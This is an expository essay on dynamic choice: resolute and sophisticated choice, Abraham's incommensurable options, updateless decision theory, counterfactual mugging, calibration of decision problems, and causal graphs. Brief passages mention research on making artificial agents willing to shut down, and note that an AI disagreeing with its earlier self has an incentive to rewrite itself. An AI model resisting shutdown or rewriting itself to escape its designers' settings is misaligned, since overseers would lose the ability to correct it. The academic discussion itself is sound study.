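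A sophisticated chooser can also pick a dominated plan when nobody is selling anything. Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, gives an example with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone tosses a fair coin before the draw. The player, who dislikes unknown odds, has these options (with Jaffray's small bonus set at 1):

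- Before the toss, she can take a sealed bet that pays 100 if the result is heads and black or tails and yellow, plus 1 whatever happens.
- If she waits, she can bet on red after either toss, for 100.
- If she waits, she can instead bet on black after heads or on yellow after tails, for 100 plus 2 whatever happens.

Before the toss, "heads and black or tails and yellow" has a probability of exactly 1/3, whatever the mix of black and yellow. Once the coin has landed, the odds of winning on the remaining color depend on the unknown mix, so she prefers red, which has known odds. She foresees this, so she compares betting on red, worth 33.3 to her, with the sealed bet, worth 34.3, and takes the sealed bet. Waiting, then betting on black after heads and yellow after tails, would have paid 1 more in every case.

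She could avoid this by comparing whole plans at the start and sticking to the best one. But a tree with 20 choice nodes and two options at each can contain more than a million plans, and ordinary backward induction can't find the best one because her preferences aren't separable. Jaffray also doubts that a person would always follow the plan that looked best at the start. He treats the decision-maker as a series of selves, one at each choice node, who want to avoid dominated plans and will compromise to do so.

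A minimal compromise would have each self avoid only those moves that belong to no undominated plan. Jaffray shows that this prevents money pumps and stops people from paying to avoid information, but it doesn't rule out every dominated plan. Two later moves can each belong to a different undominated plan and still make a dominated plan when combined. His fuller procedure prevents such combinations:

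1. Assign positive weights to the possible states of the world, as if they were probabilities, and use backward induction to find the plan with the highest weighted average payoff. Repeat this with several sets of weights. None of the resulting plans is dominated, because a plan that dominated one of them would have had a higher weighted average.
2. Keep only the branches that at least one of these plans uses.
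3. At each of the last choice nodes, let the self there tentatively select the continuation she likes best by her real criterion. Note which plan from step 1 it belongs to.
4. Move back to the preceding choice node. Consider only continuations that come whole from one of the plans in step 1 and include at least one tentative selection. The self at this node picks her favourite. If it conflicts with the selection at some later node, the self at that node gives way.
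5. Repeat until the first node. The result is one of the plans from step 1.

Steps 1 and 3 use different standards. The weights serve to generate safe plans and needn't match anything the person believes. Her actual attitude to unknown odds affects only her choice among those plans.

Suppose the weights in the urn example generate just two plans: bet on red whichever way the coin lands, or bet on black after heads and yellow after tails. The sealed bet is excluded because no set of positive weights favours it. Both later selves select red, so the procedure selects the first plan. At the outset she values that plan at 33.3, less than the sealed bet she would have taken as a sophisticated chooser and less than the other plan, which she values at 35.3. Jaffray's procedure guarantees that no available plan beats hers in every case, but the self at the first node may have to accept a plan she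 values less than the alternatives.

In a more realistic version, each self refuses any continuation that falls too far below the best she knows she could have. The procedure can then fail, because every plan may be unacceptable to at least one self.

### Abraham at the foot of the mountain

In the cases so far, the plan has conflicted with a later preference. In an example from Broome's *Are intentions reasons?* (2001), Abraham has no preference either way. God tells him to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. Broome assumes that submitting to God and saving Isaac are incommensurable, so neither is better and they aren't equally good.

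The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dynamic choice uses an example to explain the difference between incommensurable and equally good options. Kay can't rank a six-day beach holiday with her children against a two-month painting course. A seventh day at the beach would improve the holiday, but she still couldn't rank the two. If the original options had been equally good, the extra day would have made the holiday the better one.

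Abraham may reasonably set out, intending to obey. At the foot of the mountain, he may also reasonably turn back, since saving Isaac is still not worse than obeying. But by then he has damaged his son's trust, so two defensible choices have led him to a result that is definitely worse than staying at home. The grower who turned down the cooperative and then signed with the juice maker made the same kind of mistake.

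One remedy is a rule against choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. Abraham turned down staying at home, which was better than turning back, so at the foot of the mountain the rule allows only the sacrifice. A second father might first hear from God at the foot of the mountain, with a son who already distrusts him just as much. He would have the same two options with the same results, but the rule would allow either because he has turned nothing down. A model of this rule must therefore record, at each node, the options the agent has turned down. It needn't record a plan, because the rule would constrain Abraham even if he had set out without deciding what to do when he arrived.

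The rule for Abraham extends a familiar rule about menus by treating options that have lapsed as if they were still available. In Seamus Bradley's example, a person can't rank a scuba trip against a safari, even if one of them comes with an extra $50. If the two plain trips are the only options, either is permissible. If both are also available with the $50, only the versions with the money are permissible, because each plain trip is worse than something else on the menu.

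That seems sensible for the grower and disturbing for Abraham, who must kill his son because he could once have stayed at home. A defender can answer that the rule should already guide Abraham's decision whether to leave. If he knows he will follow it, he should set out only if he is prepared to go through with the sacrifice. This helps someone who is still deciding whether to leave, but it offers little help to Abraham once he has reached the mountain.

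Broome denies that an intention gives a person a reason to act. If it did, people could make an unjustified act mandatory merely by deciding to do it. He thinks intentions matter because a person's attitudes are strictly required to be consistent, and attitudes can be consistent without being justified. The encyclopedia entry describes Bratman's view, which is more favourable to plans and holds that there is rational pressure to keep to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it.

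Gustafsson rejects the similar requirement that one follow an adopted plan unless one prefers to abandon it. Applied to Abraham, the argument is that his only reason for not planning to set out and turn back was that staying at home was better, and that reason is gone once he can no longer stay at home. If he turns back, his decision to set out looks foolish, but turning back doesn't. This argument is persuasive about what Abraham should do at the mountain, but if he follows it, he has no protection against the same loss next time unless he predicts his own later choices.

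*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* applies these ideas to artificial agents that are meant to be capable and to stay willing to shut down. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences can't compel it to accept a sure loss. It meets the stronger standard of being opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain. Abraham is not opportunistic, but he is unexploitable as far as this case goes, because his preferences allow him to accept a sure loss without compelling him to.

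A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that an agent following the article's rule picks a plan when first turned on and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. If so, an observer who saw only the later choices couldn't tell whether the agent preferred what it chose or was carrying out a plan.

### Is the later node still a choice?

A believer in separability can directly answer the argument about the friend's fee. If the woman will take the 2,400 whenever she holds a marked ticket, she will never follow the path in the tree where she gambles unaided, so paying 5 is the best of the plans she would carry out. McClennen states this objection himself. On this view, people can't carry out the resolutions they make, and anyone who tries to be resolute will end up acting like a naive chooser.

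Part of the disagreement is about what a choice node represents. It might represent everything the agent is physically able to do, in which case gambling unaided is available and the woman wastes her money. Or it might represent a question the agent still has to answer. A sophisticated chooser leaves that question to her later self and can only forecast the answer now, whereas a resolute chooser already answered it when she adopted her plan.

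But if the later node is no longer a real choice, a critic can ask why the modeller drew it as one. Gustafsson raises this objection to the idea that adopting a plan makes a person unable to depart from it. People who make plans don't usually find that they can no longer depart from them. And if adopting a plan did remove options, the tree would have to show it as an extra move at the start, like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast. An exploiter could then attach a high enough cost to that move that nobody would make it, and the original problem would return.

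McClennen's defenders can say that the woman is able to take the 2,400 but reliably doesn't. Modellers already accept this combination when they leave a smaller payoff in the decision tree of an agent who always takes the larger one.

Gustafsson raises the same difficulty for people who change their preferences when they adopt a plan. Changing preferences, too, is an extra move that may have a cost. It is also an odd way to defend the original preferences, since the person has to replace them to avoid a loss.

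Suppose she keeps both her preferences and her options, and gambles anyway. Gustafsson calls this irrational because the agent prefers the 2,400 all things considered, and the descriptions of the outcomes already include everything she cares about. Gauthier has replied that carrying out a plan can still be better than what the agent would have faced without adopting it. Gustafsson answers that this comparison is wrong once she holds the ticket, because by gambling she then gives up the 2,400.

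However, the charge that she chooses against her preference is ambiguous. She goes against Fresh(n), the judgement she would have made if the subtree had been a new problem, but not against Actual(n), which for a resolute chooser contains the planned gamble. Anyone who insists that Fresh(n) shows her real preference is assuming separability. She still has to explain, though, why her judgement at the node should differ from the one she would make afresh.

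She might say that she has a second-order preference for being steadfast, meaning a preference about which of her preferences to act on. Gustafsson replies that her overall preferences should include this along with everything else she cares about. She might instead say that gambling as planned is a different outcome from gambling without a plan. Gustafsson questions why she should care about the difference, since whatever reasons she had for the plan have lapsed, and having once adopted it is no more a reason to continue than money already spent. He admits that this reply goes beyond a purely formal theory, because it limits what people can rationally want.

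Gustafsson, who includes Machina among those who put such facts into the outcomes, has a good reply about the mother. The mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" are different outcomes. Once the outcomes include that difference, the mother doesn't need to look back at the toss.

The reply works less well for the Allais tickets. Machina's formula requires only that the value of a chance of winning depend on what else the whole gamble might pay, not that one way of winning nothing differ from another. Anyone with the usual preferences accepts this dependence before the draw. To show that it ends after the draw, Gustafsson has to rely on the thought that the other 66 tickets can't matter any more, which is the original case for separability. His objections are therefore stronger against a person who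 feels drawn to the 2,400 and resists than against one who, like Machina's agents, isn't drawn to it.

### Keeping a resolution

Resisting the temptation to abandon a plan takes some effort, and Etchart-Vincent doubts that people can be counted on to make it. Machina's agents don't need willpower, because they still prefer the planned option when they reach the node. McClennen's agents do need it, and he explains their ability to keep to the plan by the interests that a person's successive selves have in common. He argues that resolute choice is feasible when both the earlier and the later self can expect to benefit from it.

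Both selves are better off if the later one can be trusted, because otherwise the earlier self will hire the friend and the later self will have the same gamble but 5 less money. But the later self would do better still if she were trusted and then took the 2,400, so their common interest doesn't remove the temptation. Jaffray adds that selves who share a mind can't hide their intentions from one another, which should make it harder to gain by betrayal.

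Etchart-Vincent discusses a further worry, from the philosopher Jon Elster, that resoluteness may be like sleep or spontaneity, which elude people who try to bring them about. The toxin puzzle suggests something similar, since a person who sees no reason to drink can't decide to intend to drink. Etchart-Vincent considers both objections too strong and cites the psychologist George Ainslie, who describes how people make private rules. A dieter who breaks such a rule once sets a precedent for breaking it again, so each temptation puts the whole rule at stake.

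Ainslie's account is plausible for diets, but the reason it gives the dieter concerns future consequences. If eating one slice of cake makes eating the next more likely, the later slices belong in the subtree, and a person who accepts separability would also refuse the first. The Allais draw happens only once, so there are no later draws to influence. A woman might still gamble on her marked ticket only because she wants to remain someone who keeps her resolutions, but that is a future benefit, and backward induction can count it. McClennen's theory requires her to gamble even when no such benefit remains.

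## Choosing whole policies instead of single acts

A resolute chooser needs a plan to carry out. A woman who draws a marked ticket without having thought about the lottery has no plan, so under McClennen's theory she has no reason to gamble. Updateless choice doesn't depend on any earlier decision. At each node, an updateless agent works out which policy was best by the probabilities it held before observing anything, then does what that policy prescribes there.

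### Two rules for one node

AlephNeil's *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* compares this rule with the ordinary one. An ordinary chooser starts with prior probabilities, crosses out the branches that her observations exclude, rescales the rest so that they add up to 1, and takes the act with the highest expected payoff. An updateless chooser crosses nothing out. In the notation used for the grower, with I for an information state and a for an act available there, the rules are:

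- Ordinary: at I, choose the act a that maximises Σ P(z | I, a) · u(z).
- Updateless: find the policy μ* that maximises Σ P(z | μ) · u(z), then at I choose μ*(I).

An updateless agent can still react to what it sees, because its policy can specify one act for dry grapes and another for wet ones. After a wet week, the ordinary grower compares 40 with 10, while the updateless grower compares whole policies worth 76 and 64. Both sell for juice. A dry week adds the same amount to both policies, and multiplying 40 and 10 by 0.4, the chance of rain, doesn't change which is larger.

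To find where the rules part, split a policy's expected payoff according to whether the agent gets to I:

U(μ) = P(I | μ) × (average payoff if it gets to I) + P(not I | μ) × (average payoff if it doesn't).

The ordinary rule uses only the first average. This does no harm as long as the choice at I doesn't affect the chance of reaching I or the payoffs on paths that miss I.

If the driver reads dispositions, the hitchhiker's choice in town affects his chance of getting there. An ordinary hitchhiker, once in town, compares a payoff of 9 for paying with 10 for refusing, and refuses. An updateless hitchhiker compares the expected payoffs of the two policies, 8.1 for paying and 1.0 for refusing, and pays.

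Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, first stated the idea in terms of a computer program with access to its own source code. The program's input contains all its memories and sensory data. For each possible output, the program works out how the world would go if it returned that output for that input. It does not explicitly update on the input. If the program never receives this input in some possible world, and that world doesn't otherwise depend on its answer, the world turns out the same whatever the answer is, so the program can ignore it.

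Some decision algorithms choose an output only for the input they receive. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes one that instead chooses the best complete table of inputs and outputs, then looks up the output for its input. The difference matters when copies of a program have to coordinate. Suppose two copies wake in rooms numbered 1 and 2, each picks the letter A or B, and they win a prize if the letters differ. If each copy considers only its own room number, it has to guess what the program would do with the other number. Choosing a whole table lets it settle on "A in room 1, B in room 2", and the other copy will choose the same table if both break ties in the same way.

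### The absent-minded driver

The grower who was abroad had two nodes in one information state, but only one could come up in any given week. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein studied a stranger case, in which a single trip passes through the same information state twice.

A driver has to leave the motorway at the second of two exits to get home. The exits look identical, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. Neither policy ever gets him home, but a random one sometimes will. Let p be his probability of continuing at any exit he comes to. His expected payoff is

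(1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best policy is therefore to continue two times in three, and it is worth 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3.

The ordinary rule is hard to apply here. Learning that he is at an exit excludes no path, because every trip reaches at least one. He doesn't know which exit he is at, and the tree gives no probability for that until he has a policy, because he reaches the second exit only if he continues at the first. Suppose he has resolved always to continue. He then passes both exits on every trip, so it seems reasonable to give each a probability of 1/2. Exiting now would be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, and continuing is worth 1, so he wants to exit. But the same reasoning would have led him to leave at the first exit, where he gets 0.

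### Counterfactual mugging

The traveller in the hitchhiker's case pays after getting his lift. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes an agent who pays and gets nothing. Omega, an honest being that predicts people's choices, tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails.

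| Policy | Heads (0.5) | Tails (0.5) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An updateless agent compares the numbers in the last column and pays. An ordinary agent, who knows that the coin came up tails, compares −100 with 0 and keeps her money. The chance that Omega asks is 1/2 under both policies, so the agents disagree only because of the other part of the formula, the payoffs on paths that do not pass through the information state. Paying can be the better policy even if Omega is fallible. If Omega is right with probability r about payers and refusers alike, paying is better when r exceeds 0.505.

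Nesov removes the usual reasons for paying. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so she couldn't have signed a contract beforehand to lose $1,000 if she refused. Paying can't build her a reputation either, because Omega will never return.

A reader's comment on the post gives a more everyday case. Two tickets remain in a draw for $10,000. While you are out, your neighbour Bob buys one of them for you with $100 of his own money, and it loses. Most people would pay Bob back. But as other readers replied, repaying him is an investment in a friendship, and Bob's purchase didn't depend on a prediction that you would repay him. The willingness to repay Bob is therefore poor evidence about the Omega case.

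*Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry, points out that causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse Omega's request, although both would have seen the value of agreeing if consulted beforehand. It adds that an artificial agent that disagrees with its own earlier assessment has an incentive to rewrite itself, which is risky. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) therefore look for conditions under which agents that use versions of updateless choice will keep their properties over time.

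### Why an updateless agent is not a resolute one

Updateless and resolute agents often act alike, but they can differ in the counterfactual mugging. An updateless agent pays whether Omega explains the game before or after the coin toss. If Omega explains it before the toss, a resolute agent can decide then to pay, and later carry out that plan. If Omega appears only after the toss, as in Nesov's story, she has no plan to carry out unless she had already made a very general resolution that covers the case.

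The two models also need different inputs. The rule for a resolute chooser takes the remaining subtree and the plan she adopted, while the updateless rule takes the whole tree and the prior and computes the policy from them. A resolute agent may adopt her plan late, in which case it will reflect what she had learned by then, whereas an updateless agent uses the same prior however late it starts thinking.

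*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tries to bring the two closer by presenting updateless recommendations as a form of cooperation with one's past self, a consideration from outside decision theory. That makes paying Omega easier to accept. But the past self in Nesov's story never asked for anything, so the agent has to cooperate with what her past self would have wanted, and she needs the updateless calculation to find that out.

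Updateless choice also does not require ranking policies by expected payoff. An updateless chooser rejects separability, so Hammond's theorem gives her no reason to obey the independence axiom, and she could rank policies by the criterion that produces the usual Allais preferences. Wei Dai uses expected utility to handle uncertainty about mathematics, but calls it a temporary placeholder.

### A node that depends on the policy

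At AlephNeil's third kind of node, the branch taken depends on the player's policy at some information state. These nodes let a tree represent Omega and the perceptive driver. AlephNeil then proposes removing them by turning each one into another choice node in the information state it depends on.

In the mugging, the node to replace comes after heads, where Omega works out what the agent would do on tails. If the agent makes a choice there herself, and can't distinguish this node from the one where Omega really asks for money, she faces a simpler problem. Someone tosses a coin out of her sight, and she can press a button that costs her $100 if the coin came up tails and earns her $10,000 if it came up heads. Almost everyone would press it.

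The same replacement turns the hitchhiker's problem into the absent-minded driver's. The traveller "chooses" once in the mind of the driver who might rescue him and once in town, with the same probability p of paying each time. If she makes no mistakes, he gets 0 if he refuses in her mind, 10 if he pays in her mind but refuses in town, and 9 if he pays both times. His expected payoff is p(9p + 10(1 − p)) = 10p − p², which is highest at p = 1. If a free ride were worth 4 and a paid one 1, his expected payoff would be 4p − 3p², as in the absent-minded driver's problem, and he would do best to pay with probability 2/3. In general, paying only some of the time is best if the fare is more than half the value of the rescue.

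That result depends on modelling the driver's prediction as her own draw from the traveller's policy, independent of the draw he will make in town. If she could foresee the result of his draw, she would stop only when he was going to pay, and he would do best to pay every time. A tree with policy-dependent nodes therefore has to specify whether the predictor responds to the agent's probabilities, to a sample from them, or to the act itself.

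To justify the replacement, AlephNeil appeals to large philosophical claims, including that no moment is objectively the present, that nobody has a persisting subjective identity, and that a person doesn't differ in principle from an automaton that works in the same way. Given the assumption about separate draws, every policy has the same expected payoff before and after the replacement, so anyone who scores policies in advance can use the simpler tree without these claims. The claims are needed to persuade someone who doesn't. The person at the button can't see the coin, but Omega has told the person in Nesov's story that it came up tails. If she is sure that she is a real person facing a real request, she will deny that the two nodes belong in one information state.

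In a tree, the modeller also has to mark which nodes depend on the policy. Wei Dai's program is supposed to find them itself, using a "mathematical intuition" about what follows if its own source code returns a given output. In the discussion under AlephNeil's post, Wei Dai concedes that this method has problems with no known solution.

### Which problems an agent can be in

Much depends on that marking in the smoking lesion problem. AlephNeil marks the lesion as an ordinary chance node, and Demski's *Coherent Care* gives a more principled reason for treating it differently from a predictor.

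Demski starts with a decision-point, which consists of an agent's beliefs, values and available acts at some moment. A decision procedure is a function from decision-points to acts. Demski uses "decision problem" for a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a world and a utility, possibly with some randomness, though many philosophers would use the term for a decision-point. The function's output can depend on which acts the procedure returns for different decision-points, including ones that never arise, but not on the procedure's code.

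Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is easy to write in this form:

1. Ask the procedure what it does on seeing both boxes full.
2. If it leaves the thousand, put the million in box B. Otherwise leave box B empty.
3. Show the agent the boxes, ask the procedure what it does, and pay out.

If a coin flip decides whether box B is filled, the first step disappears and the second no longer refers to the procedure. The two problems have the same tree and payoffs but are different functions, so this format records a difference that the tree omits.

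In a model of the smoking lesion problem, one step can decide by chance whether the agent has the lesion, and another can make cancer likely if she does. But the lesion is also supposed to make her smoke, and the decision procedure determines whether she smokes. Suppose half the population has the lesion and everybody follows causal decision theory. Then everybody smokes, with or without the lesion, and 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 1% = 50% of smokers get the fatal cancer. In the problem as stated, each of them is told that the figure is 99%. As Demski puts it, a person who knows that she follows causal decision theory either can't believe the statistics or can't believe that they apply to her.

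Demski calls the missing property calibration and defines it in two ways. A problem is observation-calibrated for a procedure if each request for an act comes with an observation, and the beliefs handed to the procedure match the true probabilities given that observation when that procedure is the one in the problem:

P_agent(x) = P_true(x | o), whenever P_true(o) > 0.

The expected utilities have to match as well. The transparent boxes pass this test for every procedure. An agent who would take both boxes never really sees box B full, so that observation has probability zero and the condition does not apply to it. The lesion problem fails the test for causal decision theory. Demski concludes that it is unfair to fault a procedure for its performance in a problem it could never be in.

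The standard claim that evidential decision theorists refuse to smoke looks doubtful too. If they never smoke, the probability of cancer given smoking is undefined for them. One of Demski's remedies is to assume that every agent occasionally slips and does something it didn't choose. If people slip as often without the lesion as with it, those who smoke by accident will get cancer no more often than anyone else, and an evidential decision theorist who knows this has no reason to abstain. But *Smoking Lesion Steelman* presents a variant that avoids an objection to the original problem. Causal decision theory solves this variant correctly, while an updateless form of evidential decision theory doesn't. So even when we score whole policies, we still have to decide which facts to treat as varying with the policy.

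David Lewis resisted requirements of this kind. He granted that a fully rational agent, who knows her own mind, may never face a Newcomb problem, but thought decision theory should also help the partly rational. Demski replies that someone designing an agent has no reason to build in a flaw and then plan around it, and that agents should in any case learn about their own behaviour over time. This is a good reply for designers, but a person who wants advice and doesn't know her own dispositions well may still believe statistics that wouldn't hold if everyone reasoned as she does.

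Demski's other condition, subjective-state calibration, counts every time the problem calls the procedure, including for the predictor's hypothetical questions. The transparent-boxes problem as written above fails this condition, because its first step tells the agent "box B is full" when the box may turn out to be empty. To fix this, the modeller has to weaken the agent's belief to "box B appears to be full" and let the agent assign some probability to existing only in the prediction. An agent with that belief can update on everything it knows and still have a reason to leave the thousand.

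Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems, but allows that the two conditions may be equally expressive. On that basis, if we judge procedures by their average utility, the better one takes one box and pays Omega. Demski presents this as an argument against the view that theories of acts and theories of policies merely answer different questions.

### Reaching the best policy from the inside

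If the agent might be inside the prediction, a causal decision theorist can endorse the updateless choice without giving up causal reasoning. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out how far this idea goes. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor simulates the agent to find out what she will do, and that she gives equal probability to being the simulation and being the real person. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. The advantage of taking one box is then

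0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500.

The calculation becomes harder when the number of simulations can vary. In another example, the predictor is right 75% of the time because it tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads, and runs a simulation on tails. The agent makes one choice if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. Cooper and colleagues mostly use a rule called generalised thirding, which gives each situation a probability in proportion to how often the agent should expect to be in it:

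P(s) = E[number of times s occurs] / E[number of choices in total].

Here the agent can be the real person after heads, the real person after tails, or the simulation after tails. Each occurs half the time, so each gets a probability of 1/3. The expected payoff from taking one box is then about $332,700 higher than from taking both.

The absent-minded driver illustrates the method without simulations. Under the best policy, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so when he comes to an exit, he assigns probability 3/5 to its being the first and 2/5 to its being the second. Suppose he treats only his present choice as open and expects to continue two times in three at any later exit.

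- Exiting now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- Continuing now is worth 3/5 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

The options tie, so he has no reason to depart from the policy. If he kept the same probabilities but thought he was choosing for this exit and any later one together, he would want to continue only one time in three, and that policy has an expected payoff of just 1. The approach that works combines causal reasoning about one choice at a time with probabilities that count his visits.

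The method also covers the mugging if Omega simulates its request whenever the coin lands heads. An agent who hears "tails" is then as likely to be in the simulation as in reality, so paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950, the same as in the table of policies. But she has to doubt that the coin came up tails, even though Nesov stipulated that it did.

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the best advance policy always passes this test when the agent or an exact copy makes every choice. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to predictors and lookalikes whose probabilities depend on the agent's in more complicated ways. If the dependence has a suitable polynomial form, a model with simulations can reproduce it exactly. If it is only continuous, such models can approximate it arbitrarily closely. If it is differentiable, the agent can use adjusted probabilities without assuming that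 anyone simulates her.

Passing the test is a weaker property than it may sound. A policy passes if an agent who expects to follow it sees nothing to gain by changing a single choice. In one of the paper's examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to cooperate with the other or testify against her. Theodora has to decide twice, with no memory of the first occasion, and both decisions must be to cooperate if they are to count. On each occasion she behaves as if she had simulated Dorothea three times and usually followed the majority. Dorothea therefore gives a probability of 6/7 to being one of the simulations. Three policies pass the test:

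| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Expected payoff in advance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best available, and the middle one is the worst. Causal decision theory with these probabilities permits the best advance policy, but an agent who expects to follow the worst one has no reason to deviate from it. She would have to compare whole policies to single out the best, as an updateless agent does from the start.

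The approach fails in some problems where a tiny change in the agent's policy can produce a large change in the prediction. In these problems, no reasonable assignment of probabilities supports the best policy. A reasonable assignment here must give some probability to the agent being each exact copy of herself that might exist, and none to her being in a situation that her policy makes impossible.

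It is also doubtful that every prediction contains someone the agent might be. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is certain to act as she does, even if it isn't a simulation. That is more plausible when the prediction comes from a detailed model of her reasoning than when it comes from a driver who has noticed that she blushes when she lies.

### What the prior has to contain

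Unlike an ordinary agent, which needs only its present beliefs, an updateless agent needs the probabilities it held before it observed anything, and it isn't obvious what those are. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* raises this problem for the 0.5 in Nesov's calculation. The agent learned about the coin and the result in the same conversation, so it never wondered how the coin would land.

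Omega's appearance is also an observation. In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, a reader invents No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Suppose the agent will meet exactly one of these beings, and it will be No-mega with probability p. The expected value of a policy of paying is $4,950(1 − p), and that of a policy of refusing is $10,000p, so paying is better only when p is less than about 0.33.

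An updateless agent's decision depends on how likely Omega and No-mega each were before either appeared, and few people have a considered opinion about that. One reply in the thread was that No-mega hardly matters once you have met Omega, but an updateless agent isn't supposed to take that meeting into account.

Mathematics raises a similar question. Suppose Omega uses the parity of the billionth digit of π instead of a coin. If the prior includes all of arithmetic, it gives one parity probability 1, and an agent should refuse if Omega actually asks it for money. If the prior leaves the digit's parity uncertain, the agent should pay as before. Demski considers which mathematical truths the prior should include to be one of the main philosophical problems for defenders of updateless choice. The updateless rule defines a best procedure for every observation-calibrated problem, but no single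 procedure is best for all of them, because the problem doesn't supply the prior. Causal and evidential decision theory may do well in fewer problems, but they don't need this extra information. An agent that later acquires concepts its prior lacked is in an even worse position, and Demski suggests that it might carry a revisable prior alongside its current beliefs.

Even with the probabilities settled, "in advance" can be ambiguous. Cooper and colleagues score policies evidentially, by the outcome one would expect on learning that the agent has them. Someone who scores policies by what adopting them would cause has to specify when the agent adopts them. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem relies on a sample of the agent's DNA taken at birth, no policy adopted after birth affects what is in the opaque box, so the best policy to adopt after birth is to take both boxes.

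### Paying when the loss is certain

The most common complaint about updateless choice is that the agent who pays Omega knowingly throws away $100. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a policy-based version of causal decision theory with the same feature. Barnett accepts that refusing to condition on one's observations is counterintuitive, but argues that it becomes a virtue in an agent that needs to give others reliable assurances. This argument supports the policy-based approach in the hitchhiker case, where the hitchhiker needs the driver to believe him, but less so in the Omega case, where the agent never had a chance to assure Omega of anything.

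A symmetrical version of the mugging gives a better argument. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An ordinary chooser refuses on both heads and tails, because nothing she does now affects the $10,000, so she always ends up with nothing. An updateless chooser always ends up with $9,900. As in McClennen's argument about the friend's fee, one way of choosing leaves the agent poorer in every case. A causal decision theorist can reply, as Lewis did about Newcomb's problem, that the prize was already out of the ordinary chooser's reach when she had to choose. And in Nesov's original version, an agent who refuses is $100 richer on tails, so the symmetrical case doesn't show that paying in the original costs nothing.

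The loss also has no upper limit, since a large enough prize on heads will justify any sacrifice on tails. In one commenter's example on Nesov's post, Omega says it would have revealed the secret of safe artificial intelligence, but now wants the agent to murder 15 people. Another commenter replied that anyone who seems to hear such an offer should think it more likely that they have gone mad. That is sensible advice, but it does not limit the loss in the thought experiment, where the offer is genuine by stipulation.

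Demski sketches how an agent could refuse Omega without being in conflict with itself. The agent could treat how the coin really landed as part of what it cares about, because it wants good results in the actual world and not in one that might have been. An agent that treats every fact this way will condition on everything it learns, as an ordinary chooser does, while one that is certain from the start about what it values will be fully updateless. Demski hasn't worked out the details of the cases in between.

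## Causal graphs with a variable for the agent's disposition

AlephNeil's policy-dependent nodes show that the driver responds to the traveller's policy, but not how the policy comes to affect her. A causal graph can show both. Its nodes are variables, such as whether the driver stops, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second.

### Variables and influences

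The grower's tree has one choice node after a dry week and another after a wet week. Leaving aside the choice she made a week earlier, her graph needs only three variables: the weather, her choice of how to use the grapes, and her payoff. The weather and her choice each have an arrow to the payoff. Another arrow runs from the weather to her choice, because she looks at the grapes before choosing. In a tree, each branch is a whole course of events, and the lines show only order in time. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, notes that a modeller can easily construct the tree from the graph. The tree doesn't determine the graph, because two different graphs can produce the same tree.

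Each variable has a probability distribution given its direct causes, and the product of these gives the probability of any complete set of values:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = Π P(vᵢ | direct causes of vᵢ).

Conditioning on a variable in such a graph means learning its value, which can change the agent's beliefs about its causes as well as its effects. Intervening on it means setting its value from outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(X = x). The operation deletes the arrows into X and drops X's own factor from the product, so only variables downstream of X can change. The grower can infer that it rained if she finds the grapes soaked, but not if she soaked them herself with a hose.

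Decision theorists often draw such diagrams only as an aid to intuition, as Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains. He prefers to write out the equations behind them. For the smoking lesion, slightly simplified, they are:

- lesion := f₁(e₁)
- smoking := f₂(lesion, e₂)
- cancer := f₃(lesion, e₃)
- payoff := f₄(smoking, cancer, e₄)

The right side of each equation determines the left, and the e's stand for everything the model leaves out. One full set of values for the e's describes one person. A modeller intervenes on smoking by replacing the second equation with "smoking := yes". This leaves the equations for the lesion and the cancer unchanged, so the chance of cancer stays the same.

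### Spohn's two graphs

Spohn had favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem since 1976, but later came to think that causal decision theorists should take only one. He begins with an ordinary decision graph, in which the act and the prediction each have an arrow to the money, with no arrow between the act and the prediction.

This graph follows two principles that Spohn regards as characteristic of the versions of causal decision theory he prefers. An agent's model assigns no probabilities to the acts she is still deciding on, and it includes no causes of those acts. The second principle follows from the first, because a variable with causes needs probabilities given those causes. The calculation therefore does not use the predictor's success rate, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

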